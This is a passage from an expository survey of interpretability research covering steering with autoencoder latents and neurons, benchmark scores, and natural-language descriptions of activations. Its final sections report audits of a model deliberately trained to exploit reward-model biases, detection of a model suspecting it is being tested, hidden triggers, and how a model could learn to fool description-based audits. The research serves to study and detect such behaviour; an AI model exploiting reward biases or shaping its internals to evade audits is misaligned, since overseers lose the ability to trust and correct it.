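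The usual procedure is to try several strengths on one set of prompts and test the best one on another. This requires a score that falls when the text gets worse. Arad and colleagues divide the number of concept-related words by the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable another model finds the text. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AXBENCH*, has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

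score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a response that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction scores 0. Increasing the strength tends to raise the concept rating and lower the instruction rating, so the best strength balances the two.

### Autoencoders on AxBench

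AxBench compares methods on 500 known concepts. Peng and colleagues cited it when they argued that autoencoders are better suited to unknown concepts. The 500 concepts came from the labels of public autoencoder latents for Gemma, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. The table gives scores for steering Gemma-2-9B at two layers.

| Method | What it uses | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
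| Prompting | a written instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | a trained edit in a small subspace | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | one trained direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | small trained additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | one direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder latent, matched by label | one direction | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder latent, best detector | one direction | 0.186 | 0.143 |

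ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, trains a single vector w to both detect and steer. Its detection score on token i is

aᵢ = max(0, w · xᵢ)

During training, it multiplies w by the average of the k largest scores in the text and adds the result to every token's activation. It then adjusts w to make responses that contain the concept more probable. A penalty keeps the detector's remaining scores low. Difference in means also produces a single direction, but it doesn't use the model's output to find it. It scored about half as much at layer 20 and less than half as much at layer 31.

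The last two rows of the table suggest that wrong labels are not the only reason the autoencoders did badly. For the last row, Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to find the latent that best detected each concept, but these latents steered no better than the ones matched by label.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

Arad and colleagues argue that the latents that detect a concept are seldom the ones that control it. They begin with the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most when multiplied by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether steering makes the model produce tokens on the list. It is the change in

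(1 − r / V) · p

when the latent is strengthened on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all the tokens the model might produce next, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

They computed both scores for 100 random latents at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both scores were low. One latent at layer 8, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it never made the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

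A few latents scored high on both measures, but they tended to promote words that accompany the concept. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" produced "lenses".

Filtering out latents with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20, which is 87% of ReFT-r1's, and 0.470 at layer 31, which is higher than ReFT-r1's. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. But their unfiltered scores of 0.293 and 0.387 were already higher than Wu and colleagues' scores, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the grading model's ratings varied. Filtering therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement at layer 31.

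The filtered averages also exclude any concept whose latent failed the filter, while ReFT-r1's average includes every concept. The results show that the output score predicts well which latents will steer well, but not that autoencoders can steer all 500 concepts about as well as a trained direction. The output score also defines a concept by a list of words, so it is less suited to a concept such as formality.

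### Selecting latents with labels

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) chooses latents using labels, which are the tags that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A latent counts as predicting a tag for a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The researchers scored every pairing of a latent and a tag with a version of F1 that heavily penalises false positives, because users often leave out tags for subjects they mention only briefly. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the best 50 pairs.

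They didn't expect one strength to suit every latent, so they tried 20 strengths for each, from 100 to 575, with 20 responses at each. On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own 500 concepts and the researchers did not train LoRA on the tags. Keeping only the best 50 pairs favours tags that happen to have a good latent. The tags may also be easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original labels.

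The procedure also loses much of the advantage of training without labels, because it needs thousands of tagged posts, plus 400 rated responses per latent to choose a strength. Someone with that much labelled data could fit a direction to each tag directly. The researchers call steering with latents "an exercise in controlled damage" and see it mainly as a way to test whether a latent's label is right.

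Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so latents chosen purely for detecting a tag usually also steered towards it. This result conflicts with those of Arad and colleagues, perhaps because the latents were of different kinds. A latent active throughout posts about baseball responds to a topic, which also affects what the model writes next, while the "primary" latent responded to a single word the model had already read.

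### Four concepts at once

None of these scores would reveal whether steering towards baseball also made the text more cheerful. Mueller and colleagues tested this kind of side effect in the experiment with generated sentences mentioned earlier. A grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
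- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment and is about science. Because the grammar determines every label, the researchers could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

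The latents looked well separated when judged by their activations. Mueller and colleagues measured how much each latent contributed to predicting each concept. The disentanglement score is 1 for a latent that helps predict only one concept and 0 for a latent that helps predict all of them equally. These scores were high for every type of autoencoder. Completeness, the reverse measure, is 1 if a single latent predicts a concept and falls as more latents contribute. Completeness was low. Sparse probes generally needed about ten latents before their performance levelled off, and with ReLU autoencoders performance was still rising at 50 latents.

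These results suggest that steering one latent might be too weak to change its concept, but shouldn't affect other concepts much. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated most with each concept value, such as past tense, and clamped it to five times its maximum in the training data, adding back the reconstruction error. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

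The results form a table with a row for each steered latent and a column for each concept. Here is an invented example with three concepts:

| Latent for | Change in past tense | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive sentiment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Science | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two ratios summarise such a table, both using absolute changes:

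selectivity of a latent = change in its own concept / sum of its changes in the other concepts

independence of a concept = change caused by its own latent / sum of the changes caused by the other latents

Selectivity is calculated from a latent's row, and independence from a concept's column. The past tense latent has a selectivity of 4 / (1 + 1) = 2, but the past tense concept has an independence of only 4 / (3 + 1) = 1, because the sentiment latent also changes it a lot. Each ratio exceeds 1 when the intended change is larger than the sum of the unintended changes.

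The next table gives the averages Mueller and colleagues found, with the best single value in brackets. The correlation is between positive sentiment and science in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
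| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The four concepts have 11 values in total, and each sum leaves out other values of the same concept, so it has seven to nine terms. With eight terms, a selectivity of 0.25 means that the target moved about twice as far as the average unrelated value, and 0.84 means nearly seven times as far. The ratios therefore depend on how many concepts an experiment includes, so comparing them across experiments with different concepts is misleading.

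Correlated training data does not explain the side effects. They were widespread even when the correlation was 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six cases. When Mueller and colleagues used gradients to select the latents that most strongly affected the last-layer probes, the effects were larger but slightly less selective.

The strength may be part of the problem, because five times the maximum is far outside a latent's normal range. The evidence is also limited to simple generated sentences and to probes, which are only a proxy for what the model would write.

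### Additive effects can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The latents therefore hardly interacted, but this does not by itself show that they control separate things.

The invented table shows why this doesn't follow. If its effects are additive, steering the past tense and sentiment latents together changes past tense by 4 + 3 = 7, sentiment by 1 + 3 = 4 and science by 1 + 2 = 3. Adding the separate effects predicts the combined effects perfectly, even though each latent changes all three concepts. Additivity means only that steering one latent has the same effects whether or not the other is also steered.

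The near-perfect additivity may come partly from how the experiment measured the effects. A vector added to the residual stream in the middle of the model is still part of the sum at the last layer. A linear probe there responds to that vector directly, and this part of the response is additive whatever the layers in between do. The probe can also register a change that has little effect on the generated text.

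If effects are additive and proportional to strength, steering a second latent can cancel a side effect of the first. In the invented table, steering the sentiment latent at full strength and the past tense latent at −0.75 changes past tense by 3 − 3 = 0 and sentiment by 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. Science still changes by 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so cancelling that too requires the third latent. Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations, and the corrections described in the first section left some interference in real models.

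### Effects that vary between prompts

Earlier work had found that steering vectors usually have the intended effect on average, but do nothing on some questions and have the opposite effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines such vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that showed a behaviour and on paired answers that didn't.

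Two measurements of the training activations, both quick to compute before any steering, predicted which behaviours would be easier to steer. The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs agree in direction. If two pairs have differences of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with each. The second is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples, measured by the distance between the two class means along it relative to the spread within each class. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to help much when a behaviour is hard to steer.

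However, high agreement between pairs doesn't guarantee selectivity. In the earlier example, where law and formality have a correlation of 0.8, suppose a researcher pairs random texts about law with random texts about other subjects. The text about law is formal and the other is not in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, so the difference in those pairs is 2u + 2v, apart from noise. The pairs therefore agree closely on a direction that mixes the two concepts.

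The effects of latents also vary between contexts. Hoang and colleagues, whose removal experiments appeared in the first section, measured how consistently each latent affects the output. They removed the latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and calculated the average cosine similarity between these changes. A high average means removing the latent changes the output in much the same direction across contexts.

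Of 239 latents selected for tasks such as copying, following an invented rule or translating a word, only three passed this test. Among latents selected for changing a city's country, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data passed. The effects of about 2,000 others mostly varied within a few dimensions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

The test is strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. A latent could raise the probability of "France" in every context and still fail because its effects on other words vary between contexts. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents instead of strengthening them, and studied only one layer of one model. But if a latent's effects on other words change with the context, side effects measured on one set of prompts may not predict those on another.

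### A test for several concepts

Anyone with an open model and a few labelled concepts can run a smaller version of the four-concept experiment:

1. Choose a target and at least three other concepts. Include those that most often occur with the target, and one that seems unrelated. For law, these could be formality, contract law and past tense.
2. Find a latent or direction for each concept, using texts that play no further part in the test.
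3. Choose a grader for each concept, preferably one that reads the generated text. Check on balanced texts that the grader for law does no better than chance at telling formal from informal texts, and so on.
4. Generate responses to neutral prompts at several strengths. For each method, pick the lowest strength that produces a fixed change in the target, such as raising the share of responses about law from 10% to 50%. Otherwise a method can seem selective merely because it does very little.
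5. Using new prompts, steer each concept in turn and fill in a table like the invented one above. Calculate both ratios, and also report the largest side effect, which a sum can hide.
6. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length. Side effects that also appear with these come from disturbing the model in general.
7. Rate fluency, and count the prompts on which the target moved the wrong way.
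8. Steer some pairs of concepts together. If the effects add up, try cancelling the largest side effect.

With 200 responses per condition, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a side effect of less than about 10 points could be noise. When one concept includes another, some side effects are expected. Steering towards contract law should also make more responses about law, so that increase should not count against the contract law latent. A test of the law latent should measure the share of legal responses that are about contract law, which should stay about the same.

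## Reading neurons or written descriptions instead

Absorption and hedging are faults of sparse dictionaries, which researchers must train before using them to read a model. Two approaches from 2026 don't use a sparse dictionary. In the first, researchers return to the model's own neurons, and in the second, they train language models to describe activations in ordinary text.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

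A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In most current language models, it multiplies two projections of the incoming activation x, after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor acts as a gate, because SiLU is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative. The neuron adds its value times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a negative value adds a positive multiple of −w. Each neuron therefore has two "poles", one for each sign, which can have different meanings.

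Neurons seemed unreadable because many respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) cites two early measurements in language models. The median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

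Superposition offered an explanation. If unrelated features share neurons, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them.

### The case against superposition in neurons

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this explanation. In 2019, he and a colleague found the circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that introduced the idea of superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

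He blames the network's unreadable last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that smaller networks will have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

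The evidence for language models is more tentative. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

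He attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on functions close to its existing one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This mixture is less arbitrary than one of cat faces and cars, but the concepts are still entangled because switching the neuron off affects all three.

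### Testing sparsity, descriptions and predictions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The tests covered three properties:

- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.
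- **Number of functions.** They traced what drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.
- **Predictability.** AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

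Random text makes the prediction test easier to pass, just as random negatives do for a probe. For example, the description "law" would score well even if the neuron responded to formal prose in general.

Tigges and colleagues also used random directions, each a mix of many neurons, as baselines. If a random direction's activity were as easy to describe and predict as a single neuron's, the tests would give no reason to prefer neurons. Such controls matter for both neurons and autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares plausible explanations of random networks to a 2009 brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish.

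### Larger models and unusual texts

The sparsity of one model doesn't show how many neurons a person would have to read in another. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

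| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders use 10 to 150 latents per layer, although their reconstructions don't have to meet the same limit on loss. A single task may involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

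The reply also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire tested.

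In a second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on text unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such tests matter for safety because the aim is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most early work described neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

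The J-lens estimates which words a vector makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to the activation h at one layer changes the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. The matrix J averages this effect over token positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here W_U is the model's output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling. The logit lens leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that directions mean the same thing at every layer. To interpret a neuron, Shone and Dunlap apply the lens to its output vector, w or −w, instead of a whole activation.

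One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the output "John". An automated description based only on the inputs did not include the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

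The 1% figure includes only unrelated concepts, so a neuron that always added law and formality together could pass this test, even though nobody could use it to change one without the other. The J-lens identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, mostly discards groups of activations that give poor results, but still uses one linear map per layer. A quality such as formality, which makes many words slightly more likely, may not stand out in a short list of words.

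Neurons can still be useful without labelled examples. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and J-lens results detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

### Superposition in the residual stream

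These results concern neurons in MLP layers, so they leave open whether the residual stream uses superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there but not among the neurons. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. She also cites a decomposition of a model's weights that yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons.

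*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published two months before Cammarata's essay, still treats neurons as mixtures of features. It adds that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, so some apparent connections between them would be useless or harmful side effects of sharing that space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

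Even if every neuron is readable, a concept in the residual stream can be spread over many of them. Suppose 100 neurons have perpendicular output vectors of length one, and each neuron has a value of 1 on legal texts. One might respond to the names of courts and another to Latin phrases. The sum of their outputs has length 10, and a probe for law might find its direction. Each neuron's vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction, and switching off one neuron lowers the probe's score by 1%. Reading the neurons one by one would not give a detector for law or a way to remove the concept. Attention modules also write to the residual stream, and a list of neurons leaves out their contributions.

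Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions an assumption behind superposition, that directions correspond to features. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only make that concept stronger. But Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. Because he trained the vectors to behave this way, the experiment shows what is possible in a model, not how models usually represent concepts.

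### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with a written description. The method uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

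1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short texts and writes what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then receives an activation h in place of a token's usual vector and writes several descriptions of it, each under 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ.
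4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce the error further.

The first step alone explains about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished systems explain 60–80%. A low reconstruction error doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depends mainly on what the text means.

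A written description can name law and formality separately without a latent for each, but the training doesn't test whether the model represents them separately. If an activation contained only law, a verbalizer could add "formal prose" with little effect on reconstruction error, because a reconstructor trained on ordinary text would have learned that the two usually occur together. Descriptions of informal legal texts would be a better test than descriptions of typical ones.

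Editing a description can also change the model's output. Like the model in the earlier study of rhymes, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, then added the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions to the activation. The model then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. The description therefore captured something that influences the output, but the edit changed three related ideas, so it doesn't show that text can change one concept alone.

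### Results in audits

The method is most useful when an investigator doesn't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

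Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected, but the rates are useful only for comparison and do not measure how strongly the model believes anything.

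In a harder test, an AI agent had to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It had then learned to exploit most of these biases. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned of them as documented biases.

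Agents with the written descriptions could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. However, the descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the biases, and descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models. Searching the training data worked well on its own when agents could search only the part that contained the invented documents.

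### Fluent descriptions and faithful ones

Many statements in these descriptions are false. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether a single statement was true. The frequency of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

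Those checks work because anyone can compare the description with the text, but a statement about what the model believes or intends can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, itself a language model, could infer things that the activation does not contain. In the audit of Haiku, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented documents. Its description of the biases might have come from those weights instead of the activation. An auditor can use the description as a lead either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence of what the audited model was representing at that moment.

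A description may also miss information that is in the activation, because some information may be hard to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Generating a description of about 500 tokens for each activation also takes too much compute to be practical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens of text, whereas a linear probe needs only one projection per token.

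Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them with other methods. An outside commentary, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that if developers rewarded a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions, the model could learn to produce such activations without becoming any safer. The descriptions would then no longer be useful for audits.
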